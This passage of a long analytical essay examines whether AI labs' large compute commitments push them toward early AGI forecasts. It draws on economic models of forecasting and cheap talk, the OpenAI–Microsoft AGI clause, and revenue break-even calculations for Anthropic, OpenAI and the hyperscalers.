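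Amodei said nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute in 2027, and he doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than spending $300 billion. Patel replied that the extra spending would matter if a competitor spent the trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also said the industry was on course to buy the amounts Patel had in mind by 2028 or 2029. He would not give figures for Anthropic, but said Patel's guess of about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028 was too low.

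The newsvendor rule supports Amodei's caution about purchases for the next year or two. A lab should buy enough for a boom only if the chance of the boom is greater than Co/(Cu + Co), which is 1/3 in the ordinary case and 2/3 with the risk of ruin. Amodei put the chance of the capability arriving within three years at about 50%. If the chance that revenue would then follow quickly were also only 50%, the chance of a boom would be 25%, too low to justify the order in either case. A lab can therefore sincerely believe in short timelines and still decline to place an order that could ruin it.

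Purchases for 2030 are harder to defend in this way. Amodei found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before then, which suggests a probability well above 2/3. At that level of confidence, Anthropic should buy enough compute for its share of the boom, even at the risk of ruin. But it doesn't have to place those orders yet, since compute takes a year or two to build and reserve. Its orders in 2027 and 2028 will test Amodei's long-term forecast better than its orders in early 2026.

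Amodei has a weaker answer to Patel's point about AI geniuses who start their own companies. If AI could earn large sums without waiting for existing firms to adopt it, revenue would follow capability much sooner, and Anthropic would have reason to buy more computing power now. Amodei replied that some delays have little to do with customers, since even a brilliant new drug has to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. That is persuasive for medicine, but less so for software or AI research, where an AI could do most of the work inside the data centre.

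We can infer even less about companies' timelines by comparing their purchases. Amazon planned $200 billion of capex for 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Their older businesses can absorb a mistake, so overbuying costs them less (their Co is lower), and they can buy more than Anthropic even if they expect AGI later.

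A lab's orders also depend on how much others will finance. Lenders would normally want a higher return from Anthropic than from older companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that guarantees from Google and Broadcom make the loans cheaper, and that both companies benefit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. The size of Anthropic's orders therefore partly reflects its suppliers' confidence and their wish to sell.

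Large binding orders show that a lab expects a lot of revenue over the next few years, or is at least willing to risk its future on getting it. But ordinary AI could bring in the same revenue, so the orders can't show whether the lab's leaders expect AGI in 2028 or 2035.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

The more money for compute a forecast attracts, the sooner the capability it predicts can arrive. Suppose a capability needs 100 times as much compute as labs have today. If their compute triples every year, as Amodei estimated for the industry, they will have enough in about 4.2 years. If the forecast attracts enough money for compute to quadruple every year instead, they will have enough in about 3.3 years, roughly ten months sooner. This assumes that compute is the only obstacle, and the effect would be smaller if labs also needed new ideas or better data.

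Forecasts also affect suppliers. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors inside them. According to Dylan Patel, Carl Zeiss did not expect to need mirrors for 100 machines a year by the end of the decade when 2026 began, but by August it did. He thought even this was too few, and that suppliers so far from the final customer react slowly. Without enough mirrors, labs could not get the compute they want in 2030, however much money they had.

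Moore's law helped the chip industry coordinate its suppliers. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps in the 1990s. Chip makers, investors and governments could plan their research and investment around the same expected rate of progress.

AI companies can treat the growth of compute in much the same way, since chips and gigawatts are easy to count and suppliers can plan for them years ahead. Engineers could measure whether a new chip had kept up with Moore's law and, if it was slightly late, correct their plans for the next one. AGI is much harder to schedule because AI labs don't agree on what it is, and nobody has a list of the remaining steps. Companies can pay for more attempts, but they can't guarantee that researchers will find the missing idea on time.

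Computing power also does little to speed up customers' lawyers or drug regulators, so a forecast may hasten the capability more than it hastens the revenue needed to pay for it. Sarma and colleagues add that an optimistic forecast can provoke regulation that changes the course of development.

Forecasts can also make compute more expensive. Dylan Patel expects that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt to get around 70% of the world's new compute in 2028. At $50 million, each dollar they raise would buy less than a third as much compute as it does at $15 million.

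## Why might large commitments push a company to predict early success?

Once a lab has signed for years of computing power, it needs investors, researchers and suppliers to expect an early payoff, even though signing taught it nothing new about AI. Signing may also change what its leaders believe. Or large commitments and optimistic forecasts may go together because investors give the most money to people who were already very optimistic.

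### Persuading investors

A chief executive can as easily say that AGI will arrive in 2028 as in 2035. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that a better-informed speaker who wants something slightly different from the listener will reveal only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose a lab knows how many years away AGI is, and investors know only that it is between zero and ten, with every date equally likely. Investors want to plan for the true date, but the lab wants them to plan for a date one year too early, because they would then invest more. If investors believed exact dates, a lab that knew AGI was six years away would say five. Investors would realise this and add a year, so the lab would say four, and before long investors would learn nothing from an exact date.

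A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the lab says only "soon", for anything up to seven years, or "later", for anything beyond that. Investors who hear "soon" plan for the middle of the range, 3.5 years, and those who hear "later" plan for 8.5. If the lab knows success is exactly seven years away, it would like investors to plan for six. Both plans are 2.5 years from six, so either word suits it equally. It prefers "soon" if success is any closer and "later" if it is any further away. The lab therefore has no reason to lie, but investors who hear "soon" don't learn whether success is one year away or six.

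The dividing line in this example falls at 5 + 2b years, where b is the number of years by which the lab wants to mislead investors. When b is 2.5, the line reaches ten years, so "soon" covers every possible date and investors learn nothing from it. When b is only half a year, the lab can use three different messages. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which a speaker who wants the same action whatever the truth is can't convey any information. A lab that always wanted as much money as possible would be in that position.

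The model predicts that a lab that needs money will make vague forecasts, but not that it will mislead investors. Investors who hear "soon" and plan for 3.5 years are right on average. A lab can make them too optimistic only if some of them take its forecasts literally or underestimate how much it needs the money. The day OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding in February 2026, Altman told CNBC (2026) that he had no timeline to give, but also called AGI a "near term thing". This fits the model's prediction of a vague, early message, although an honest person who was unsure of the date might say the same.

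Lying usually has a downside, if only the risk of being found out. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies cases between those where lying carries no penalty and those where claims can be verified, and finds that speakers routinely exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear. For example, a lab that expects AGI in six years would say five, and investors would add the year back. Nobody would be deceived, but the lab couldn't safely say six, because investors would assume seven. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) suggest that lying in managers' earnings forecasts may carry fairly little risk, because US law protects many projections.

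### Staff, suppliers and power companies

A lab that pays its staff partly in shares can hire more cheaply if recruits expect those shares to become very valuable soon. Forecasting an early date for AGI encourages that expectation and makes the work seem urgent. But researchers at a lab see its results every day and talk to friends at other labs, so they are hard to mislead. If recruitment drives early forecasts, we should expect the boldest ones to be aimed at people outside the field.

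Promising a technology with many uses may help a company as much as predicting an early date. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on sociologists of technology who argue that a technology with vague uses attracts more kinds of supporter than one with a single purpose. A drug company and an army can each imagine what AGI would do for them, and can stay hopeful if one application fails. This is harder with a narrow product such as insulin.

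A supplier like Carl Zeiss needs to know how many mirrors to make in 2030. It cares whether the machines that use them lead to AGI only if that affects orders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC that Amazon spends on infrastructure 18 to 24 months before that infrastructure can earn money. He also said that the OpenAI deal was "very much in our projections" when Amazon announced its $200 billion of capex for 2026. So Amazon was planning around OpenAI's expected demand before either company had announced the contract.

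A supplier that doubts a customer's forecast can ask for money. AEP Ohio, for example, requires data centres to back their forecasts with minimum monthly payments. Labs that need to win over suppliers therefore have more reason to exaggerate future demand, in gigawatts and dollars, than to name an early date for AGI.

### Discouraging rivals

A company can sometimes keep competitors out by building more capacity than it needs. Avinash Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, showed why this can work. Once a firm has paid for a factory and can't get the money back, rivals know that it will keep producing even at low prices, so they may decide not to enter the market. A forecast adds little further deterrence once the factory is built.

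Deterring competitors is a weak explanation for early AGI dates, because a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028 doesn't specify which lab will build it. A rival that believes the prediction may hurry instead of giving up, and investors may fund the rival too. A lab that wants to discourage competitors would do better to claim that it is far ahead, or to publicise its contracts at their headline value, including the parts it could cancel.

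### Money already committed

People can become more confident in a choice simply because they have made it. Robert Knox and James Inkster (1968), in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time*, asked racegoers to rate their horse's chances, some just before placing a $2 bet and others just after. Those who had already bet were more confident, although they had learned nothing new about the horses.

Being responsible for a failing decision can also make people spend more on it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had business students invest a company's research money in one of two divisions, then told some of them that their division had done badly. These students put more new money into the failing division than students who had inherited the same situation.

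If AI leaders react in the same way, their private forecasts should also become more optimistic after they sign, and they should be slow to postpone a date when the evidence disappoints them. A need to persuade investors would not explain either pattern. But a $2 bet and a classroom exercise are weak evidence about a company whose finance staff plan for several levels of demand, as Rao says Anthropic's do. Lenders and directors can also stop a chief executive from committing more money after a disappointment, while nobody could stop the students.

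### Optimists win the money

Suppose the evidence points to AGI in 2035, and three founders estimate 2030, 2035 and 2040. If investors back the founder who says 2030, the best-funded forecast is five years earlier than the evidence suggests, even though all three founders gave honest estimates. That founder will also buy the most compute, so large commitments and early forecasts go together.

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate produced the best-known evidence that optimistic leaders spend more. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they held on to valuable options in their own company's shares much longer than a cautious person would. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), they found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for companies with overconfident chief executives. When a deal was announced, the buyer's share price fell by an average of 0.9% if its chief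 executive was overconfident, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

Their earlier paper, *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), found that overconfident chief executives overinvested when their companies had plenty of cash but held back when they needed outside money, because they were reluctant to sell shares they believed the market undervalued. This pattern fits Alphabet or Meta better than Anthropic or OpenAI, which depend on outside investors. It would apply less in a boom, however, because a founder has no reason to think shares are undervalued when investors are just as optimistic.

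### Forecasts made to win funding

Public works offer a better test of whether the need for money distorts forecasts, because researchers can later check the forecasts against actual use. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries, worth $59 billion. The forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, by 106% on average, so railways typically carried about half the passengers their promoters had forecast.

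Road forecasts were also inaccurate, with half of them off by more than 20%, but they were not too high overall. Actual traffic was 9.5% above the forecast on average. Road builders want funding too, so wanting money can't by itself explain the rail figures. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that rail promoters have more reason to exaggerate because they face stiffer competition for funds. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was one of the most common causes that people involved in the rail projects gave for the errors.

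*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), an earlier study of 258 projects by the same three researchers, concluded that lying best explained the low cost estimates. Their main argument was that the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Forecasters should have learned from honest mistakes in that time, unless they benefited from keeping the estimates wrong.

In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman put more weight on sincere optimism. Planners focus on the details of their own project and ignore how similar ones turned out, so each new team can sincerely make the same mistake. Flyvbjerg later wrote with Lovallo that delusion and deception both contribute.

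Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013) that neither is strictly necessary. If governments choose projects partly because their forecasts look good, they will build a disproportionate number whose forecasts happened to be too high. The forecasts for the finished projects could then be badly inflated even if the forecasts for all proposed projects were unbiased. The three founders above are an example of the same effect.

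Private investors also seem to fund projects based on optimistic forecasts. In *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts*, Robert Bain (2009) found that traffic on about 100 privately financed toll roads averaged about 77% of the forecast. Government money may still be easier to win, since officials don't risk their own savings.

The rail figures shouldn't be used to correct an AGI forecast. A rail promoter may need funding only once and may have left by the time the line opens, whereas a lab has to answer to its investors every year. Passenger numbers, unlike AGI, also have an agreed definition. The studies do show that forecasts can remain too high for decades in a field where they help to win money, even when anyone can check the results.

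### Contracts that turned on AGI

For several years, OpenAI had a more direct reason to care when AGI arrived, because a clause in its agreement with Microsoft gave AGI's arrival legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft announced a major revision in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and the current terms on April 27, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

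| Terms | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights, which covered only technology that came before AGI |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion of profit for early investors | Microsoft's commercial rights |
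| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | No test mentioned | The payments run through 2030 regardless |

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of new revenue once a panel agreed that AGI had arrived. The share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to object, which is presumably why they wanted a panel to decide.

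However, predicting AGI in 2027 would not have saved OpenAI any money until the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. The prediction could even have caused trouble with Microsoft, because its shareholders would learn that some of its valuable rights might soon lapse. The 2023 definition gave OpenAI even less reason to exaggerate technical progress, since it depended on whether OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion.

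The April 2026 terms remove most of this incentive. OpenAI will keep paying the same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The AGI clause no longer affects the payments, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. However, Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the company's rights to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October terms, those rights would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

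Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI may have created a different kind of incentive. Amazon paid $15 billion at the start, and OpenAI said another $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". During the negotiations, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives.

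The final contract did have two triggers. According to Amazon's quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon had to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. Amazon could also buy them earlier. GeekWire found that the companies had blacked out the definition of the milestone in the public filing, so the link to AGI was never confirmed. The obligation would have expired at the end of 2028.

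Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", and GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not a condition. His statement rules out a clause like Microsoft's, under which rights end at AGI, but not a payment that falls due at AGI. OpenAI's phrase "in the coming months" is better evidence against a demanding AGI test, since few people expected OpenAI to pass one so quickly.

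The question no longer affects OpenAI's incentives, because Amazon has now paid in full, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports. Amazon paid although OpenAI had neither gone public nor achieved the required technical breakthrough, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from August 1. Amazon agreed to pay the rest after new terms with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to sell through Amazon's cloud. Neither the Amazon investment nor the Microsoft revenue share now gives OpenAI a known payment for reaching AGI.

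### "Deep hype" and the case against AGI promises

Some critics think that the promise of AGI exists largely to attract money. Belsunces Gonçalves calls it "deep hype", meaning long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Deep hype describes a future too vague to check, so it attracts money and attention for longer than ordinary hype, which is soon tested against results. The paper lists several uncertainties that help sustain deep hype, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, what it will be used for and what it will be worth. Venture capitalists can profit from all of them, because they look for companies that might grow enormously and don't require them to earn money yet.

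The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that AGI that is "always on the horizon" keeps investment flowing into the computing infrastructure that the biggest companies need. On this view, warnings that AGI could destroy humanity also help the companies by making the technology seem extremely powerful.

Both accounts identify a plausible motive and explain how vague promises can persist after disappointment. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical. It relies on selected statements by AGI leaders and does not compare them with statements made when the companies needed less money. The AI Now Institute shows who benefits from talk of AGI, but a correct forecast would benefit the same companies. If both promises and warnings count as promotion, it is hard to see what statement by an AI leader could count against the theory.

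The AI Now Institute also claims that AI companies "constantly assert" that AGI is weeks or months away, but its examples include a forecast of two years and one of five to ten, the latter from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows that many researchers disagreed with the labs in early 2025, but not that money caused the disagreement. The labs may also have known more about their own models.

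Deep hype is also hard to reconcile with the idea that commitments produce early dates. If a promise works because nobody can check it, a company should avoid naming a year. Yet Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that people can check. A lab with bills due in 2028 may need to name an early date despite that risk, or its leaders may believe what they say.

### Reasons to predict a later date

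Large commitments also make a failed forecast more expensive. A lab that has to borrow every year until 2030 still needs its lenders' trust in 2027. If a missed prediction raised the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the lab would pay an extra $1 billion a year. For a lab that cared only about money, the most useful date to predict for success would be after its next funding round but before its largest bills are due.

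This penalty is weaker for AGI forecasts than for revenue forecasts, because a company that misses can argue about the definition of AGI. Altman told CNBC that people now define AGI in different ways. It is much harder to dispute whether revenue reached $100 billion. Labs are therefore likely to forecast revenue more carefully than AGI, especially where investors could sue over a misleading statement.

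Companies that sell shares to the public can also gain by promising too little. Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn found in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (2002) that, among companies with similar results, shares in those that met or beat analysts' forecasts did better than shares in those that missed them. This gives chief executives a reason to keep expectations low enough to beat. Altman told CNBC that progress was perhaps faster "than even I expected", a remark that impresses investors only if his earlier forecast was more modest. But the reward for beating expectations comes every quarter, so it probably affects a company's revenue forecast for next year much more than it affects a predicted date for AGI.

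A lab that predicts AI will be able to do most jobs also has to explain what will happen to the people who do them. In the same CNBC interview, after discussing the $110 billion, the presenter raised Jack Dorsey's plan to cut 40% of his company's staff because of AI. Jassy answered that AI would replace some jobs and create others. Forecasts of early success can anger voters and provoke regulation, which gives leaders a reason to sound less certain in public. The AI Now Institute thinks the prospect of AGI has so far had the opposite effect, persuading US governments to help the companies and leave them alone. If so, political pressure may not push companies towards later forecasts until the predicted job losses seem real.

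Rapid progress can also make newly bought equipment look obsolete. Jassy pointed out that data centres can last 30 to 40 years, but the chips inside them lose their value much sooner. If AI soon helps engineers design far better chips, a lender who accepted today's chips as security could find them worth very little. A lab with a long lease might have to keep paying for old chips while its competitors rented new ones.

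Better AI models can have the opposite effect if they run on existing chips, since each chip then does more valuable work. Rents for Nvidia's H100 rose as some labs ran short of compute, although newer chips were already available. So a company with a lot of hardware to pay for gains from predicting better models and strong demand, but not from predicting a sudden leap in chip design. This is awkward for a lab that expects AI to speed up every kind of research, because that would include research on chips.

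## Does the spending pay off only if AI advances very fast?

A lab that can pay for its compute by selling roughly today's AI has little need to promise AGI soon. But in October 2025, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments people were proposing for the coming decade.

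In 2023, Cahn had first calculated how much AI needed to earn, starting from about $50 billion a year of spending on AI chips. He doubled that figure to cover the cost of running the chips in a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using them could keep a 50% margin. AI had to earn $200 billion for each year of chip purchases, at least $125 billion more than it was earning, according to Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn*. By 2024 chip sales had tripled, and the same calculation gave $600 billion.

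By October 2025, people were talking about 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. At Amodei's price of $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, these would cost between $1 trillion and $3.75 trillion a year, while ChatGPT's annualised revenue was a little over $12 billion. More subscribers could hardly close a gap that wide. Cahn's conclusion is therefore reasonable for plans of that size, but the contracts labs have signed are much smaller.

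Two months later, Cahn (2025), in *AI in 2026*, predicted that AGI would slip into the 2030s while people kept adopting AI as fast as ever. He put AI revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic and OpenAI alone now have a combined annualised revenue of about $118 billion, which is a reason to reconsider whether ordinary revenue could pay for the spending without very fast AI progress.

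### Anthropic's break-even point

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year, according to Rijo's report on the company's amended S-1. Earlier accounts put the quarterly figure slightly lower, at $16.8 billion. Anthropic's commitments due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, mostly for compute, total $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. To pay for them, revenue has to average about 1.6 times the third-quarter rate.

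Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17.0 billion, of which $12.1 billion went to compute and infrastructure for research and serving customers. The other $4.9 billion, some of it paid in shares rather than cash, equaled 30% of revenue. If that percentage stays the same, only 70 cents of each dollar of revenue is available for compute.

There may also be more compute to pay for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside the stated total. The table's last row assumes the worst case, that all of it is due by the end of 2030.

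| What revenue has to cover | Average revenue needed per year | Multiple of third-quarter rate | Steady growth that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated commitments only | $106 billion | 1.6 | 22% a year |
| Commitments and other costs | $152 billion | 2.2 | 40% a year |
| The same, with the extra compute payments | $202 billion to $211 billion | 3.0 to 3.1 | About 57% a year |

Anthropic could also owe less, because about 24% of its total commitments are conditional or come with termination rights, based on figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If Anthropic could drop the same share of the payments due by 2030, it would need about $116 billion a year to cover the rest and its other costs.

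Anthropic could easily reach these growth rates if its revenue kept rising by 47% every three months, but its growth is slowing. Revenue had risen by 144% in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If each quarter's growth were again about a third of the previous quarter's, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, too little to pay even for the stated commitments.

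Anthropic would have time to adjust, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sales in November raised more than $100 billion. If revenue never grew again and other costs stayed at 30%, Anthropic would have about $202 billion left for compute by the end of 2030. Together with its savings and credit, this would roughly cover its compute bill. EconoTimes reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations.

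Paying suppliers is much easier than rewarding shareholders, however. A company that used up its savings in this way would be worth far less than investors paid for it. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. That revenue is five to nearly seven times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic went public at about $1.5 trillion, which would require revenue of roughly $535 billion to $700 billion at the same ratio of valuation to revenue. Its investors therefore depend on rapid progress much more than its suppliers do, and investors are also the people it most needs to persuade.

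### OpenAI's break-even point

OpenAI had about $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its projected compute bill is $750 billion "through 2030", but the burden depends on when that period starts and how much of the bill falls after 2030.

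| Compute bill and period | Average per year | Multiple of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion, 2026 to 2030 | $120 billion | 2.4 |
| $750 billion, 2026 to 2030 | $150 billion | 3.0 |
| $750 billion, all still to pay between December 2026 and the end of 2030 | $184 billion | 3.7 |
| $750 billion, spread over eight years | $94 billion | 1.9 |
| $856 billion, 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion | 3.4 |

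The eight-year case has some basis, because OpenAI has contracts that run past 2030. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, describe a $138 billion, eight-year agreement with Amazon and a $250 billion spending commitment to Microsoft, for which OpenAI has given no timetable. But the $750 billion is a forecast of spending by 2030, so spreading it over eight years would mean OpenAI had cut its plans.

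In the July presentation that Stan describes, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate between those years, about 77% a year, it would total around $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same period. So even if OpenAI met its forecast, its revenue would fall nearly $100 billion short of that spending, which doesn't include staff costs.

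OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million.

If companies predict early dates because they need money, OpenAI should make bolder forecasts than Anthropic. But Anthropic's Amodei gives odds for particular years, while OpenAI's Altman told CNBC in February that he had no timeline to offer. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, though two chief executives are too few to settle it.

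### The industry and the life of a chip

The hyperscalers buy most of the equipment, so the industry as a whole has to earn back their capex. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A chip that costs $30,000 adds $10,000 a year to expenses if its owner writes it off over three years, or $5,000 a year if it does so over six.

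The largest technology companies expected to spend $745 billion in 2026. For 2027, Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs projected in June that the hyperscalers would spend $1.1 trillion, with a high case of $1.4 trillion, while most analysts expected about $920 billion. Using Hammond's $1.1 trillion, the two-year total is $1.845 trillion. Suppose that 60% of this goes to chips and other computing equipment, and the rest to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. Suppose also that after electricity, staff and other running costs, half of AI revenue is left to pay for equipment, or 40% in a harsher case.

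| Life of a chip | Yearly cost of equipment bought in 2026 and 2027 | Revenue needed if half is left for equipment | Revenue needed if 40% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $406 billion | $812 billion | $1.015 trillion |
| Five years | $258 billion | $517 billion | $646 billion |
| Six years | $221 billion | $443 billion | $554 billion |

If OpenAI follows its forecast and Anthropic grows by 40% a year, the two will take in about $240 billion in 2028. That is just over half of what the industry needs in the easiest case here, and less than a quarter in the hardest. The rest would have to come from sources such as other companies' AI products, or advertising and search businesses that earn more because of AI. Some of the capex pays for ordinary cloud computing, which doesn't depend on AI revenue.

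A longer accounting life makes profits look better without changing what the company paid. Whether the chip pays off depends on how long customers will pay enough to rent it. Rents for Nvidia's H100 rose in 2026, which supports assuming a life of five or six years. But if new chips were plentiful and the rent fell to $0.70 an hour, as Dylan Patel thought possible, it would cover only half the chip's cost of $1.40 an hour.

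Chip life also affects the case for betting on AGI. A chip installed in 2026 that wears out in three years can't earn anything from an AGI that arrives in 2032. Its owner would have to recover its cost from ordinary AI, or buy another generation of chips and wait again. Cahn thought the most notable risk of AGI arriving later was that the hyperscalers' current equipment would be obsolete by then. An investor who uses AGI to justify buying today's chips therefore needs it to arrive while those chips still work, which favours an early forecast.

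### Margins, prices and research

Labs charge many customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

A falling token price doesn't necessarily hurt a lab. If better software lets the same chips produce twice as many tokens, the lab can halve the price and earn just as much from each chip, as long as customers buy twice as many tokens. But a price war could hurt the lab by lowering prices faster than costs, since rents under long contracts stay fixed.

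Whether a lab breaks even depends on how much revenue it earns per dollar of compute, including compute used for research. If other costs equal 30% of revenue, the lab needs $1.43 in revenue per dollar of compute. In an example Amodei gave in February, half of the compute served customers and earned $3 per dollar, so revenue was $1.50 per dollar of total compute. If research used 70% of the compute instead, revenue at the same prices would be only 90 cents per dollar of total compute.

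In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $12.1 billion on compute, about 80% of it for research. It earned about $6.80 in revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers, or $1.35 per dollar of all compute, slightly too little to break even after other costs. If competition cut revenue per dollar of customer compute by a fifth, revenue per dollar of all compute would fall to $1.08. If Anthropic instead cut research to 60% of compute and could sell all the extra capacity at the same price, it would rise to about $2.70.

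The $6.80 figure may make Anthropic's finances look better than they are, since some of the costs of serving customers could be recorded elsewhere in its accounts. PitchBook had used data on compute to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of only about 44%. By Anthropic's own measure, which excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because of expensive short-term compute.

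Cutting research would do the most to make a lab profitable, but it is also the hardest step for a lab to take alone. A lab that stopped training new models would soon be selling old ones against rivals' better products. If all the labs cut back together, each could earn more from the compute it already has, even without AGI.

### Capability or continued adoption

The easiest way to tell whether an estimate depends on a capability forecast is to ask whether it would still hold if models stopped improving. Companies could still introduce today's tools to more of their staff and learn to use them better. This could plausibly produce revenue growth of 22% to 40% a year at Anthropic, although 40% a year would bring its annualised revenue to almost $290 billion by the end of 2030.

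Anthropic's existing customers account for much of its growth. In September, they were spending on average about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). By then, more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous year. This looks like adoption, but customers may have spent more because the models improved a great deal during that year.

OpenAI's recent experience suggests that continued adoption is hard to separate from improvements in the models. Landymore reports that customers have not increased their spending and that insiders attribute the company's flat revenue largely to the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. If a lab needs a noticeably better model every few months to keep growing, a forecast of continued adoption also assumes modest progress in capabilities, though far short of AGI.

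There is room for wider use. According to the Chinese account of Hammond's note, only 12.6% of people used AI every day, about two percentage points more than a year earlier. Workers estimated their total productivity gain at 2.2%, up from 1.6%. About 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity in their first-quarter earnings calls, but only 2% could say how much AI had added to profits. These figures could mean that the market has barely started to grow, or that most workers have tried AI and found it only slightly useful.

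OpenAI's forecast is harder to justify with adoption alone, because $350 billion of revenue in 2030 is seven times its current rate, and Anthropic and Google are competing for the same revenue as they grow. To meet the forecast, OpenAI probably needs models that can take over whole jobs instead of helping with parts of them. Spending trillions of dollars a year on 100 gigawatts or more of capacity would certainly require such models to pay off. The hyperscalers' returns depend heavily on how much AI improves their older businesses, which depends mostly on adoption.

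### The best estimates and who made them

The technology analyst Benedict Evans gave the clearest answer to Cahn in January 2026, when he told the Guardian that generative AI could transform whole businesses without ever becoming AGI (Milmo, *'We could hit a wall'*). Evans expected AI to change advertising, search, software and social networks, and compared the spending with oil and gas extraction, which costs about $600 billion a year. That comparison soon became outdated, because the largest technology companies expected to spend more than that in 2026 alone. Evans publishes independently but used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

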